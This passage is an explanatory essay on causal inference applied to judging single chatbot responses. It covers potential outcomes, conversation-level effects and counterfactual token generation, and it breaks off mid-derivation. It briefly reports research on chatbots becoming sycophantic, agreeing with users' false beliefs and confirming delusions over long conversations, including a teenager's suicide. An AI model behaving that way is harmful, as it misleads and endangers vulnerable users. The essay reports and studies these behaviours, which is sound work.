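# The fundamental problem of causal inference and verdicts on single AI responses

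## What does it mean to say that one AI response made a difference?

The fundamental problem of causal inference is that nobody can observe, for one person at one moment, both what followed an action and what would have followed its alternative. The name comes from statistics, where the problem arises for drugs, school programs and fertilizers, and it arises in the same way for AI responses. When a person asks a chatbot for advice and gets an answer, nobody can observe what a different answer would have led to. Yet anyone who claims that the answer helped or harmed that person is comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Statisticians usually express this comparison in terms of potential outcomes, defining an effect as the difference between two outcomes, only one of which occurs.

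Suppose people ask a chatbot whether a symptom, such as a cough that won't clear, can wait. The chatbot gives either response A, which says the symptom can wait, or response B, which says to see a doctor this week. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the condition is worse a month later and 0 otherwise. The example and its numbers are fictitious.

A *unit* is one person who receives a response in one situation at one time. Imbens and Rubin (2015), in *Causality*, the opening chapter of a textbook on causal inference, treat the same person at a later time as a different unit, because people become more or less sensitive to a drug, evenings differ from mornings, and some headaches start out worse than others. Someone who asks about a cough in March and again in April therefore counts as two units.

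Each unit has two *potential outcomes*. Y(A) is what would happen if the person received response A, and Y(B) is what would happen if the same person, at the same moment, received response B. The *individual effect* of A relative to B is the difference between them:

Y(A) − Y(B)

Since Y = 1 is the bad result, an effect of +1 means that the person does worse under A than under B, and −1 means the reverse. Saying that the response made a difference to someone means that their effect is not zero. A yes-or-no outcome allows only four possible pairs of outcomes under A and B, called *response types*.

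| Response type | Y(A) | Y(B) | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse only under A | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Worse only under B | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Worse either way | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Well either way | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Imbens and Rubin go through the same four pairs for a headache and an aspirin. A finer outcome measure, such as a symptom score from 0 to 10, would allow many more pairs and effects of many sizes, but we could still observe only one outcome from each pair.

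An effect in this sense is always relative to an alternative. Holland (1986) complains that general discussions of causation pay too little attention to this in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, the paper that gave the fundamental problem its name. The effect of A relative to B might differ from its effect relative to a third response that told the person to go to an emergency department that night. The claim "The answer harmed her" is therefore incomplete until the speaker names the alternative. The textbook chapter gives the example of a woman who got a good job because she went to college. Without college, she might have joined the military or an artists' colony, and the job she would otherwise have had is only loosely defined until someone specifies which.

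The definition compares two states of one person at the same later date, one under each response. This differs from comparing the person before and after the conversation. If the cough is worse a month later, it might have worsened under either response.

Holland adds that it must have been possible for the unit to receive either cause. On this view, a student's schooling can be a cause of a test score, but the student's race cannot. Chatbot replies meet this condition because the language model computes a probability distribution over possible messages, given the conversation so far, and the system draws its reply from that distribution. The same question at the same moment could therefore have brought B instead of A. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) treats the AI's messages this way when it applies potential outcomes to conversations.

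### The assumptions behind the notation

The symbol Y(A) mentions one person's response and nothing else. That brevity depends on two assumptions.

One is *consistency*: the outcome that an observer sees is the potential outcome of the response the person received. If D is 1 for a person who received A and 0 for a person who received B, then

Y = D · Y(A) + (1 − D) · Y(B)

so that D picks out which of the two values comes to light. The status of this equation is a matter of some disagreement. Grigoryan (2026), in *Potential outcomes and causal estimands*, a set of lecture notes, treats it as a definition of what "observed" means. Fresh and Shin list consistency among their assumptions and tie it to the demand that the intervention be well defined. The gap is smaller than it looks. The equation is trivial once Y(A) stands for a single value, and the real question is whether it does.

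A person may not have a single outcome under response A if A comes in several versions. Imbens and Rubin describe two tablets that are both labeled "aspirin", one fresh and one so old that it has lost part of its strength. Someone whose headache would go away after the first but not after the second has no single outcome "under aspirin". Similarly, a chatbot can tell one person only that a cough can wait, and tell another that it can wait unless they develop a fever or breathlessness. If the added warning would change what a person does, then "said it can wait" covers two different treatments. The textbook says researchers can either study each version separately or redefine the treatment as a tablet picked at random from the mixed supply. The second option suits a system that samples its wording, but the outcome under A may then be a matter of chance. When A and B are each one fixed text,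 as in the cough example, this problem doesn't arise.

The other assumption is *no interference*, which means that a person's outcome does not depend on which responses other people received. Imbens and Rubin give an example in which it fails. Two people with headaches share a room, and either one will complain if they don't take an aspirin, which keeps the other's headache going. Each person then has four potential outcomes instead of two, one for each combination of who takes an aspirin, and six pairs of outcomes to compare. The assumption can also fail among chatbot users, since a person told "see a doctor this week" may bring along a partner who was told "it can wait".

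Interference can also occur between people who never meet. If a popular chatbot sent everyone with a cough to the doctor in the same week, waiting times would grow and the advice would help each person who followed it less. Imbens and Rubin make a parallel point about job training, which can become less valuable to one trainee when a large program leads many others to seek the same jobs. This worry is more serious for a system that answers many people at once than for a single doctor giving advice.

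Rubin combined the two requirements under the name *stable unit treatment value assumption* (SUTVA). Data alone do not establish it, so at some point the researcher has to rely on knowledge of the subject. For example, one could test for interference by putting people in rooms in pairs, treating one member of some pairs and watching the other, but that experiment assumes that what happens in one room does not affect the next.

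### Ten people, seen whole and seen in part

Suppose ten people ask about the cough, and an observer can see both potential outcomes for each of them. Imbens and Rubin's example of such an observer is the angel in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who shows George Bailey the world as it would have been without him. The angel's table for the ten people might look like this:

| Person | Y(A): "it can wait" | Y(B): "see a doctor this week" | Individual effect | Response type |
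|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | Worse only under A |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Worse either way |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Worse either way |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Well either way |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Well either way |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Well either way |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Well either way |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Well either way |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Well either way |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Well either way |

The choice between A and B matters to one person in the group. Person 1 gets worse on hearing that the cough can wait and does not get worse on hearing the other advice. Persons 2 and 3 get worse whatever the chatbot answers, perhaps because treatment no longer helps at this stage. The other seven are well in a month under either response. Nobody in this group is worse only under B, though such people are easy to imagine: someone might catch an infection in the waiting room or react badly to an unnecessary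 drug. (A definite 0 or 1 in both columns presupposes that there is a fact about the outcome that never happened, and that presupposition is in dispute.)

Now suppose there is no angel, and that Persons 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 received A and the rest received B. We would know only the following.

| Person | Response received | Y(A) | Y(B) | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | ? | ? |
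| 2 | A | 1 | ? | ? |
| 3 | B | ? | 1 | ? |
| 4 | A | 0 | ? | ? |
| 5 | A | 0 | ? | ? |
| 6 | A | 0 | ? | ? |
| 7 | B | ? | 0 | ? |
| 8 | B | ? | 0 | ? |
| 9 | B | ? | 0 | ? |
| 10 | B | ? | 0 | ? |

Every entry in the last column is gone because each was the difference between two outcomes, and the second table shows only one of them. Persons 1 and 2 now look the same, since both were told the cough could wait and both got worse. But Person 1 got worse because of the response, while Person 2 would have got worse anyway.

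Each person's observed outcome narrows the four possible response types to two. Someone who received A and got worse is either "worse only under A" (effect +1) or "worse either way" (0), so A cannot have protected that person. Someone who received A and stayed well is either "worse only under B" (−1) or "well either way" (0). Someone who received B and got worse is either "worse only under B" (−1) or "worse either way" (0), and someone who received B and stayed well is either "worse only under A" (+1) or "well either way" (0). In one of the two remaining types, the choice of response always made no difference, and even a very bad outcome cannot rule that type out without some further assumption or evidence. Across the group, the ten question marks under Y(A) and Y(B) can be replaced with zeros and ones in 1,024 ways, all of which fit what the observer saw.

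A larger group would not help with this. With a million people, we would observe a million outcomes and miss a million others, so we still would not observe a single individual effect. Grigoryan calls this a problem of identification, which concerns what we could learn even from unlimited data. It is unrelated to sampling noise, which shrinks as data accumulate. Rubin has described causal inference as a missing-data problem for the same reason, and it is an unusual one because at least half of the potential outcomes are always missing.

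### Holland's statement and its history

The statistician Paul Holland wrote in 1986 that nobody can see both potential outcomes of a unit u, one under a treatment t and the other under its alternative c, and that "it is impossible to observe the effect of t on u". He stresses the word *observe*. His first example is a fourth grader who spends a year in a new arithmetic program. The test at the end of the year shows the child's score under that program, but the child never gets a score under the standard program.

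The other illustration is a light switch. Anyone who flicks the switch and sees the light come on feels sure that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, even though they can't observe that. Holland replies that this confidence rests on an assumption about how lights behave. If the light had already been flickering on and off for no apparent reason, flicking the switch would prove much less. A cough that can clear up or get worse by itself is closer to the flickering light.

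Holland held that causal inference is still possible. We can learn about the missing outcome from outside the single observation, for instance if we have good reason to think that two units are alike. A randomized experiment can also estimate the average effect over a group, though it doesn't reveal the effect on any individual unit.

The idea is older than its name. The earliest explicit statement of it that Holland found was a paper the statistician Jerzy Neyman read in London in 1935. Neyman had published an earlier one in Polish in 1923, which appeared in English much later as Splawa-Neyman (1990), *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*. He wanted to compare crop varieties on a field of many plots. He imagined an urn for each variety, containing one ball per plot, with each ball showing the "unknown potential yield" of that variety on that plot. Whenever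 someone draws a ball from one urn, the balls for the same plot disappear from all the others, which is the step from the angel's table to the observer's.

Neyman's formula for the error in comparing two varieties contains the correlation between their yields on the same plot. He could not calculate it directly because he could observe only one of the two yields on any plot. He advised setting the correlation to 1, its highest possible value, and accepted that the resulting error estimate would often be too large.

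The 1935 paper started a dispute with Ronald Fisher, the founder of the modern theory of experimental design, over what an experiment should test. As Holland reconstructs it, Fisher's hypothesis of "no effect" meant zero effect on every plot, while Neyman's meant zero effect on average. Neyman thought it "uninteresting and academic" whether the treatments affected separate plots, so long as the averages agreed. That view is sensible for someone who harvests the whole field, but it is harder to defend when the treatment is a response to people with a cough, because a response with zero average effect can still harm some people and protect others.

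For decades, statisticians used Neyman's notation for potential outcomes only in randomized experiments. According to Imbens and Rubin (2015), in *A Brief History of the Potential Outcomes Approach to Causal Inference*, the same people switched to a notation for observed outcomes alone when they analyzed nonexperimental data. Rubin extended potential outcomes to such data in the 1970s, beginning with *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (Rubin, 1974), which recommended randomization whenever possible but defended carefully controlled nonrandomized data as a reasonable and often necessary substitute. This broader use took roughly another quarter century to become widely accepted. Gelman (2017), in *Donald Rubin*, calls it a "conceptual leap" to treat the two potential outcomes as separate variables when at most one of them can be observed.

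## Is the cause a single message, a whole conversation or the system behind it?

The cough example has one question, one answer and an outcome a month later, but many chatbot conversations are longer. Someone who reads that a cough can wait may then mention night sweats, or ask whether it is safe to fly, and the chatbot answers that too. If the cough is worse a month later, a person who blames "the response" might mean the first answer, a later one, the whole conversation or the system that wrote all of it. Each of these has to be compared with a different alternative, so each has its own effect, and one effect can be large while another is zero.

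Fresh and Shin, who work in political science at Duke University, separate these causes in a framework for experiments in which people talk to an AI. In their running example, researchers randomly assign each participant to a chatbot instructed to be civil or to one instructed to be confrontational. The participant discusses politics with it and then answers questions about democratic institutions. A researcher might have any of several effects in mind, although the study seems to measure just one, the effect of a civil conversation.

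### Seven causes in one conversation

Suppose the AI sends the first message, and then the user and the AI take turns. The *history*, H, is everything both sides have written up to some point. A *policy*, π, is the rule that turns a history into the AI's next message, or into probabilities for possible next messages. It covers the operator's standing instructions, the model's training, and the settings that control how random the wording is. A response, in the sense used so far, is one message that a policy produced after one history.

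In the table, E[ ] stands for an average over people, and the prime mark (′) for the alternative.

| Cause | Average effect | Question it answers in the civility study |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment to a condition, z | E[Y(z) − Y(z′)] | What if researchers put people in the "uncivil" group instead of the "civil" group? |
| Opening message, m₀ | E[Y(m₀) − Y(m₀′)] | What if the chatbot begins with an insult instead of a greeting? |
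| Policy, π | E[Y(π) − Y(π′)] | What if a company deploys one system instead of another? |
| Message, m, after history H | E[Y(H, m) − Y(H, m′)], for a given H | What if the chatbot insults the user at this point instead of conceding? |
| Whole conversation, c | E[Y(c) − Y(c′)] | What if people have this exchange from start to finish instead of that one? |
| Feature, d | E[Y(d) − Y(d′)] | What if the conversation is uncivil instead of civil? |
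| Cumulative exposure, e | E[Y(e) − Y(e′)] | What if people read ten uncivil messages instead of two? |

Randomization identifies the average effect of whatever researchers assign at random, which in most studies is the condition. For example, *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) randomly assigned 915 American adults who had never completed colorectal cancer screening to one of four conditions: no message, expert-written material, a single AI-generated message, or a chatbot that used motivational interviewing, a counseling style that draws out people's own reasons for change. Both AI conditions raised people's stated intention to take a stool test by about 13 points out of 100, compared with 7.5 for the expert material. The trial did not detect a difference between the chatbot and the single message, although people spent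 an average of three minutes longer with the chatbot. These results don't show what any one of the chatbot's messages did, and some of its conversations may have gone very well while others put people off.

Fresh and Shin imagine two participants, both randomly assigned to the uncivil group, to show why the effect of a condition differs from the effect of a conversation. One is a 40-year-old therapist who soon steers the exchange toward civility, and the AI follows much as a real person would. The other is a 22-year-old internet troll who immediately insults the AI and sets off an escalation. A reader of the transcripts would rate the therapist's conversation as fairly civil and the troll's as extremely uncivil. Although the assignment was random, the participants' personalities helped determine how much incivility they met with, and those personalities probably also affect what they think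 of democratic institutions. Any difference in those views between people who had civil conversations and people who had uncivil ones would therefore partly reflect their personalities.

For this reason, the effect of a whole conversation is very difficult to study. To estimate it from the data, researchers would have to assume that the conversation people ended up having was unrelated to how they would have fared anyway. Counting uncivil messages to measure cumulative exposure doesn't help, since the troll helped produce that number too.

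The effect of a policy avoids this problem because the policy is in place before the user writes anything. It is also the effect that matters most to a company choosing between two systems. But it averages over conversations that may have little in common, and it requires everyone in a group to deal with the same policy. That requirement fails if the developer updates the model halfway through the study, or if the system applies what it learned from earlier users to later ones.

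When the AI speaks first, its opening message likewise comes before anything the user writes. With most chatbots the user speaks first, so the AI's first reply already depends on who is asking and how. The advice about the cough is such a reply, and its average effect is E[Y(H, A) − Y(H, B)], where the history H contains the person's question.

### Why the effect of one message is hard to find

The message effect compares two ways of continuing a conversation that is the same up to that message. Everything after it may change, so the effect of telling someone that a cough can wait includes the effects of whatever questions and answers follow.

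To estimate this effect from ordinary conversations, researchers need to assume *sequential ignorability*, which means that among conversations with the same history, the choice of the next message had nothing to do with how the user would have fared. In an invented example of what goes wrong if we ignore the history, 200 people ask a chatbot about a cough, and its response makes no difference to whether any of them get worse. Of the 100 who mention that they are short of breath, the chatbot tells 80 to see a doctor and 20 to wait, and 40% of each group get worse. Of the 100 who don't mention breathlessness, it tells 20 to see a doctor and 80 to wait, and 10% of each group get worse. In total, 34 of the 100 people told to see a doctor get worse (32 + 2), compared with 16 of the 100 told to wait (8 + 8). The advice to see a doctor looks harmful only because the chatbot gave it more often to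 breathless people, who were more likely to get worse anyway. The gap disappears if we compare the two responses separately among people who mentioned breathlessness and people who didn't.

Fresh and Shin doubt that comparing people with the same history is enough, because the text may not capture a person's changing beliefs, interest or style, which could affect both the next message and the outcome. This problem is more serious for human conversations than for chatbots. A doctor can notice that someone looks pale and choose different words, but a language model can respond only to its input. If a log contains all of that input, including standing instructions, stored memories and any documents the system looked up, then two users with identical logs and the same model had the same chance of each possible reply, even if they differed in other ways. The problem remains when researchers have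 only part of the input or replace the history with a summary.

With complete logs, the larger problem is *positivity*, the requirement that each message being compared has some chance of appearing after the given history. A chatbot that has been gentle with a distrustful user for twenty turns might practically never turn rude. Even if both messages are possible, a history of several turns is nearly always unique. Comparing breathless people with one another worked because there were 100 of them, but after a long conversation there may be no second person with the same history who received the other message.

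The problem also arises outside conversations. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, reanalyzed a survey experiment whose participants read texts of a few sentences about American support for the Hong Kong protests of 2019. The original researchers had assembled the texts at random from components that allowed more than 500,000 combinations. Readers could not influence the next sentence, so sequential ignorability held by design. Positivity was still the main difficulty, because the earlier part of a text can nearly determine what comes next. In the reanalysis, the effect of mentioning an American commitment to Hong Kong depended on where in the text it appeared. The effect of a statement in a long conversation could easily depend on its position too.

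When researchers have too few identical histories, they can pool similar ones, but then the same message may no longer be one definite treatment, as consistency requires. Fresh and Shin give the example of an AI that writes "I understand your concern about democratic institutions." The user may take this as sincere after a long and respectful exchange, but as patronizing or sarcastic after a series of dismissive replies. People in these two conversations therefore receive different treatments, even though they read the same sentence.

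Studies of existing chat logs often report only associations. For instance, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) labeled messages by content, such as whether the chatbot discouraged self-harm, and related each label to the number of messages left in the conversation, controlling for the message's relative position. If a kind of message tends to come before many more messages, it may have kept the person talking. Or the person may already have been absorbed in a delusion, which led them both to prompt such messages and to keep talking.

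### Warmth comes with other things

People often care less about an exact text than about some quality of it, and might ask whether a chatbot's warmth harmed someone. Suppose that d is how warm a message is and b is everything else about it that affects the outcome, such as its length, accuracy and willingness to disagree. The effect of warmth is then

E[Y(d, b) − Y(d′, b)]

with b the same on both sides. Real messages that differ in d usually differ in b as well. Fresh and Shin call the resulting error *feature bundling bias*, and randomizing whole messages does not remove it, because each message brings all its features with it.

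Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, measured some of the other changes that come with making a model warmer. They trained five language models on replies reworded to be warmer without changing the content. Across four sets of questions, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.43 percentage points higher than the originals'. When the user stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points. The warm models' replies were also shorter, at 734 characters against 877. Two models trained to be cold did about as well as the originals or better, so the errors came from the training for warmth and not from extra training itself. A user who switched to one of the warm models would therefore get more warmth, more agreement, more mistakes and shorter replies. If that user then did badly, it would be hard to say which of these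 changes was responsible.

Whether this is a problem depends on what we mean by warmth. Nakamura and Imai suggest that a treatment should include every feature that necessarily changes with it, and that researchers should hold fixed only what could have stayed the same. For example, a writer can add a sentence about an American commitment to Hong Kong without changing the rest of the text, so the rest can be held fixed. But changing a passage's ideological orientation requires changing its rhetoric and content, so these belong to the treatment. By this test, agreement is separate from warmth, since a warm reply can still tell users that they are wrong. But a system trained to be warm may still produce the two together, and a company deciding whether to release it needs to know their combined effect.

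Researchers have two main ways to separate features. They can adjust for the other features statistically, as in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which uses a language model's internal representation of each text to account for qualities such as length. They can also write texts that differ in only one respect. *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* (2026) includes a method in which a generative model adds or removes one attribute in an existing text.

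Even a small edit can change more than its author intended. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions and found that a language model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they only paraphrased a sentence and left the gender alone, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time, so the first result is little evidence of gender bias. With the same check, they still found a clear gender bias when models predicted people's occupations from biographies. These tests used language models as readers. An experiment with human readers could also include a paraphrase of the original response, to measure how much of an apparent effect comes from a change of wording alone.

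### Randomizing closer to the message

Fresh and Shin recommend that researchers decide which cause they care about and then randomize as close to it as they can. To study a message, they can randomize at a particular turn. For example, whenever someone with a cough mentions breathlessness, the system could choose between A and B at random. The user's traits still influence the conversation up to that turn, but not which of the two messages comes next. The result is an average effect at the turns where the researchers intervened. It may not apply at other points in a conversation, or to people who never mention breathlessness.

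Since conversation histories are nearly unique, researchers would usually group them by some summary, such as low, medium or high civility, and estimate a conditional average effect within each group. An uncivil message might do a lot of damage in a friendly conversation and none in a hostile one. The overall average depends on how many conversations of each kind there are, so it can differ between two populations even if the effect within each group is the same in both. If the message at that turn isn't randomized, this approach also requires the summary to capture everything that influences both the message and the outcome.

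In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026) used repeated randomization in a real course, but they randomized activities after a conversation, not messages within it. For five weeks, 25 psychotherapy students practiced with simulated patients. After each session, the system randomly chose one of four review activities, which differed in whether they included AI feedback and whether students reflected on the whole session or on particular things they had said. The median student was randomized seven times.

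Students rated how much they had learned on a 7-point scale. Compared with general reflection without feedback, adding AI feedback alone raised the rating by 0.05 points, and making the reflection more specific lowered it by 0.55. Neither difference was statistically significant. Doing both raised the rating by 1.29 points (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 2.29). The effect of one feature seems to depend on the other, so AI feedback has no single effect here. The estimates also average over students and their earlier experiences in the course. Ratings were available for only 91 of the 171 sessions, and they may be a poor guide to actual learning, since the activity students rated highest was followed by weaker use of questions in the next session.

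Other designs leave the messages to the system but give researchers more control over the conversation. Researchers can use a policy so strong that the chatbot keeps its tone almost whatever the user writes. The therapist would then have less room to calm things down, though her replies would still shape the exchange. Researchers can also limit the AI, and possibly the user, to a fixed menu of messages, so that the same conversation histories recur and allow comparisons. This makes the exchange less like a real conversation, and a message from the menu can still mean different things at different points.

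If researchers can't assign the feature they care about, they can use the assigned condition to influence it. Assignment to the uncivil chatbot makes the troll's conversation more uncivil and leaves the therapist's much as it was. Under further assumptions, researchers can estimate the average effect of incivility on people like the troll, whose conversations the assignment changed, but not on people like the therapist. One assumption is that the assignment affects attitudes only through incivility, which would be false if uncivil conversations were also shorter and their length affected attitudes. Another is that the uncivil chatbot makes nobody's conversation more civil, though some people might respond to rudeness with extra politeness.

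Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, make use of the randomness in a chatbot's choice of reply and treat every exchange as a "micro experiment" with one participant. Their method requires a record of the reply that the user saw, another reply that the system could have sent, and the relative probability of the two. Suppose that both were equally likely and that one was warmer. The estimate is then

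E[Y, if the user saw the warmer reply] − E[Y, if the user saw the less warm reply]

over all the pairs that differ in warmth. This largely gets around the shortage of identical histories, because no two users need to have the same history or the same pair of replies. It works even if traits that nobody recorded influenced which pair the system produced.

The result is the effect of warmth as that system produces it, including any extra agreement or brevity that comes with it. In the paper's example, a language model writes pitches for loans, and the more concrete pitches may also contain more stories or appeals to guilt. If concrete pitches do better, a platform can improve its results by choosing the more concrete of each pair, but it can't conclude that concreteness was the reason. As in any randomized experiment, the estimate is an average effect, not an individual one.

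### Harm that builds up

These designs make it easier to estimate the effect of a message, but a single message may be the wrong unit to study. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argue that mental health risks from chatbots often build up over a long dialogue, with no single tipping point. They describe users who drift toward delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, they add, can also occur without any overtly unsafe message. One of their cases involves a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT, including more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts.

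Most safety tests grade the chatbot's final message in a short scripted exchange. Newer tests often run for five turns, but harmful conversations can run to hundreds. Morrin and colleagues want evaluators to assess the dialogue as a whole and report, turn by turn, when the chatbot first confirms a delusion, whether it keeps doing so, and when it offers help.

A conversation can cause harm even if no single message in it does. Suppose that someone raises the cough five times in one long conversation, that she puts off seeing a doctor for too long if at least three of the five answers say it can wait, and that changing one answer would not change the others. If all five answers say it can wait, replacing any one of them leaves four, and she still gets worse. Each message therefore has an effect of zero. Replacing all five would have kept her well, so the conversation as a whole has an effect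 of +1. A reviewer who checked the messages one at a time would correctly find that each had no effect, but would be wrong to conclude from this that the chatbot had no effect.

Now suppose that exactly three of the answers say it can wait. Replacing any one of the three would have kept her well, so each has an effect of +1. These effects add up to 3, but replacing all three together also changes her outcome by only 1. So in general, we can't find the effect of a conversation by adding up the effects of its messages.

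It is less clear how often harm builds up this way. There is reasonable evidence that chatbots get worse over long exchanges. Morrin and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 200,000 simulated conversations, in which models performed worse over several turns than in one, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. The evidence about users is weaker. It includes individual cases, which have no comparison, and surveys that link heavy chatbot use to poorer mental health. The surveys run into the therapist-and-troll problem again, because people whose mental health is getting worse may use chatbots more.

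Transcripts alone can't answer the question, since two people can write similar things in different states of mind, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. Morrin and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how certain people are of their beliefs after a conversation, whether they would still consider contrary evidence, how strongly they want to continue, and how they sleep that night. They also propose supervised experiments that compare chatbot settings, such as levels of sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users and flatter them). These would estimate the effects of policies, including effects that build up over many messages. They still consider it essential to check individual replies for acute hazards.

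## Can running the AI again show what would have happened?

Nobody can return a person to the moment before a conversation, but a chatbot is software, and its developer can run it again on the same input any number of times. Suppose that a chatbot told a woman her cough could wait, and that the company had considered adding an instruction to recommend a doctor when in doubt. To find out whether the instruction would have helped her, we need to know what the chatbot would have written with the instruction in place, and what would then have happened to her. If R is the reply she received and R′ is the reply she would have received, the effect on her of leaving out the instruction is

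Y(R) − Y(R′)

We can learn something about R′ by running the chatbot with the instruction, but we learn nothing about Y(R′), which is what her health would have been a month later if she had read that reply.

Resolving the first unknown is occasionally enough. If the chatbot would have sent exactly the same text with the instruction, then R and R′ are the same reply, and the instruction would have made no difference to her. If someone has already named the comparison response, as with A and B in the cough example, we know its text without a rerun, and running the chatbot again can show only how likely it was to send B.

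In a longer conversation, a different first reply might have led the woman to write something else, and the chatbot's second reply would have depended on what she wrote. The log contains only her answers to the replies she received. So a developer can rerun the chatbot up to the first changed reply, but then needs another source for her next message. In practice, this is often another language model playing her part.

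### When repeating the experiment works

Holland describes two ways to learn an individual effect and calls them both the "scientific solution". One is to give the same unit both treatments in turn and measure the outcome after each. This requires *temporal stability*, meaning that the outcome under a treatment doesn't depend on when the unit receives it. It also requires *causal transience*, meaning that the first treatment and its measurement don't affect the second outcome. We rely on both assumptions whenever we flick a switch off and on to see what it does.

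The other way is to use two units and assume *unit homogeneity*, meaning that both have the same potential outcomes. The researcher gives A to unit 1 and B to unit 2 and takes the effect to be Y₁(A) − Y₂(B). Laboratory scientists prepare samples that look identical in every relevant respect. Holland points out that this makes the assumption plausible but does not prove it.

Software can nearly meet these conditions. Suppose an AI coding agent changes a program and a test then fails. If an engineer saved a snapshot of all the files, installed packages and data beforehand, she can restore it, apply a different patch and run the same test. Restoring the snapshot removes every trace of the first patch, so causal transience holds. If nothing outside the snapshot affects the test, temporal stability holds too. She could also run two copies of the snapshot side by side, which relies on unit homogeneity.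 If the test fails with the agent's patch and passes with the other, she has learned the individual effect of one patch relative to the other.

This still assumes that the snapshot contains everything that affects the result. A test might depend on the date, on a distant server, or on which of two parallel processes finishes first. Such a test resembles Holland's flickering light. The engineer can check for this problem by running the same patch several times from the same snapshot. If the results vary, they must depend on something the snapshot doesn't fix. The method also shows only outcomes inside the snapshot, such as whether a patch breaks a test. It can't show whether customers would have left because of the bug.

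Holland's conditions fail for a person who has already read response A. The chatbot could give her response B a month later, but her cough may have cleared up or gotten worse by then, so temporal stability fails. Deleting the conversation resets the chatbot, but she still remembers A and may have canceled an appointment because of it, so causal transience fails too. The second trial would show the effect of reading B after A, which is a different treatment from reading B first. Repetition is more reasonable for brief effects that leave little behind, such as the effect of larger type on her reading speed.

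Comparing her with a similar person has a different weakness. In the cough example, Persons 1 and 2 might have had the same age, symptoms and medical history, yet B would have helped only Person 1. If researchers had given B to Person 2 and used the result in place of Person 1's missing outcome, they would have calculated an effect of 1 − 1 = 0, when the true effect on Person 1 was +1. The two people would need the same potential outcomes, and no record of their characteristics can guarantee that.

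### Reusing the noise behind a reply

Repetition works better with the language model than with its user, because the model keeps no memory between runs unless the product adds one. The same version with the same settings and input therefore starts from the same state every time. Its replies still vary, because the system draws each *token* (a word or part of a word) at random from the model's probabilities. If the chatbot says in 60 of 100 reruns that the cough can wait, we have a good estimate of how likely that reply was. We still don't know what it would have written on the original occasion with a different instruction but the same randomness.

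Two research groups proposed a way to answer this question in 2024. Both treat the choice of a token as a fixed calculation on the model's probabilities and some random noise. The calculation has three steps.

The first step describes how the system chose the original token. Each possible token t has a score, which is the logarithm of its probability p. The system adds a separate random number U to each score and chooses the token with the largest total:

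chosen token = the t with the largest value of log p(t) + U(t)

The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability that U is at most x is exp(−exp(−x)). This noise makes the system choose each token with exactly the probability that the model assigned to it.

Suppose the whole reply is one token, either "wait" with probability 0.6 or "see" (a doctor) with probability 0.4. Their scores are −0.51 and −0.92. If the noise is 0.2 for "wait" and 0.5 for "see", the totals are −0.31 and −0.42, so the chatbot says "wait".

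The second step recovers the noise, which requires no inference if the system saved it. If not, the observed reply narrows down the possible values. Because the system chose "wait", the noise for "see" can't have exceeded the noise for "wait" by more than 0.41, the gap between the two scores. Many pairs of numbers satisfy this condition, and the method samples from them according to their probability.

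The third step is to make the change and reuse the noise. Suppose the added instruction lowers the probability of "wait" to 0.5, so that both scores are now −0.69. With the same noise as before, the totals are −0.49 for "wait" and −0.19 for "see", and the chatbot says "see", so the instruction would have changed the reply on this occasion. For a reply of many tokens, the system repeats the calculation at each position, with the new text generated up to that point as the model's input.

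Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, built a text generation method that records the noise used to pick each token. They saved the state of the random number generator at each token, which takes much less memory than saving a random number for every word in the vocabulary. They tested the method on two small open models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. In their illustration, the original output gives the model's favorite color as blue, the color of the sea. If "blue" is changed to "purple" and the model continues with fresh noise, the new text may thank the user for asking and ask a question back. With the original noise, the new text describes purple as the color of lavender, which keeps the form of the first answer. Reusing the random seed alone would not achieve this, because the edited text becomes part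 of the input and the random draws no longer line up with the same positions. The researchers also used the method to look for demographic bias in the models' output.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, instead inferred the noise from finished text. They asked how a given sentence would have read if an altered version of the same model had written it. The models included GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B, and the alterations included shifting a model's internal representations in a chosen direction, editing a fact it had learned, and training it to follow instructions. Even narrowly targeted alterations had side effects. For example, interventions aimed at gender also changed completions unrelated to gender. Such side effects are hard to see by comparing two ordinary outputs, because random sampling would make them differ anyway.

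### One reply, many possible alternatives

These methods give an answer only because they assume a particular noise mechanism. Suppose again that the chatbot says "wait" with probability 0.6 under the original prompt and 0.5 under the changed one. If it said "wait" under the original prompt, what is the probability that it would also have said "wait" under the changed one?

Let q be the probability that the noise produces "wait" under both prompts. The answer is q divided by 0.6, because we consider only the occasions on which the chatbot originally said "wait". The two probabilities limit q in both directions:

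- It can be at most 0.5, since "wait" under both prompts can't be more likely than "wait" under the changed prompt alone. The answer is then at most 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83.
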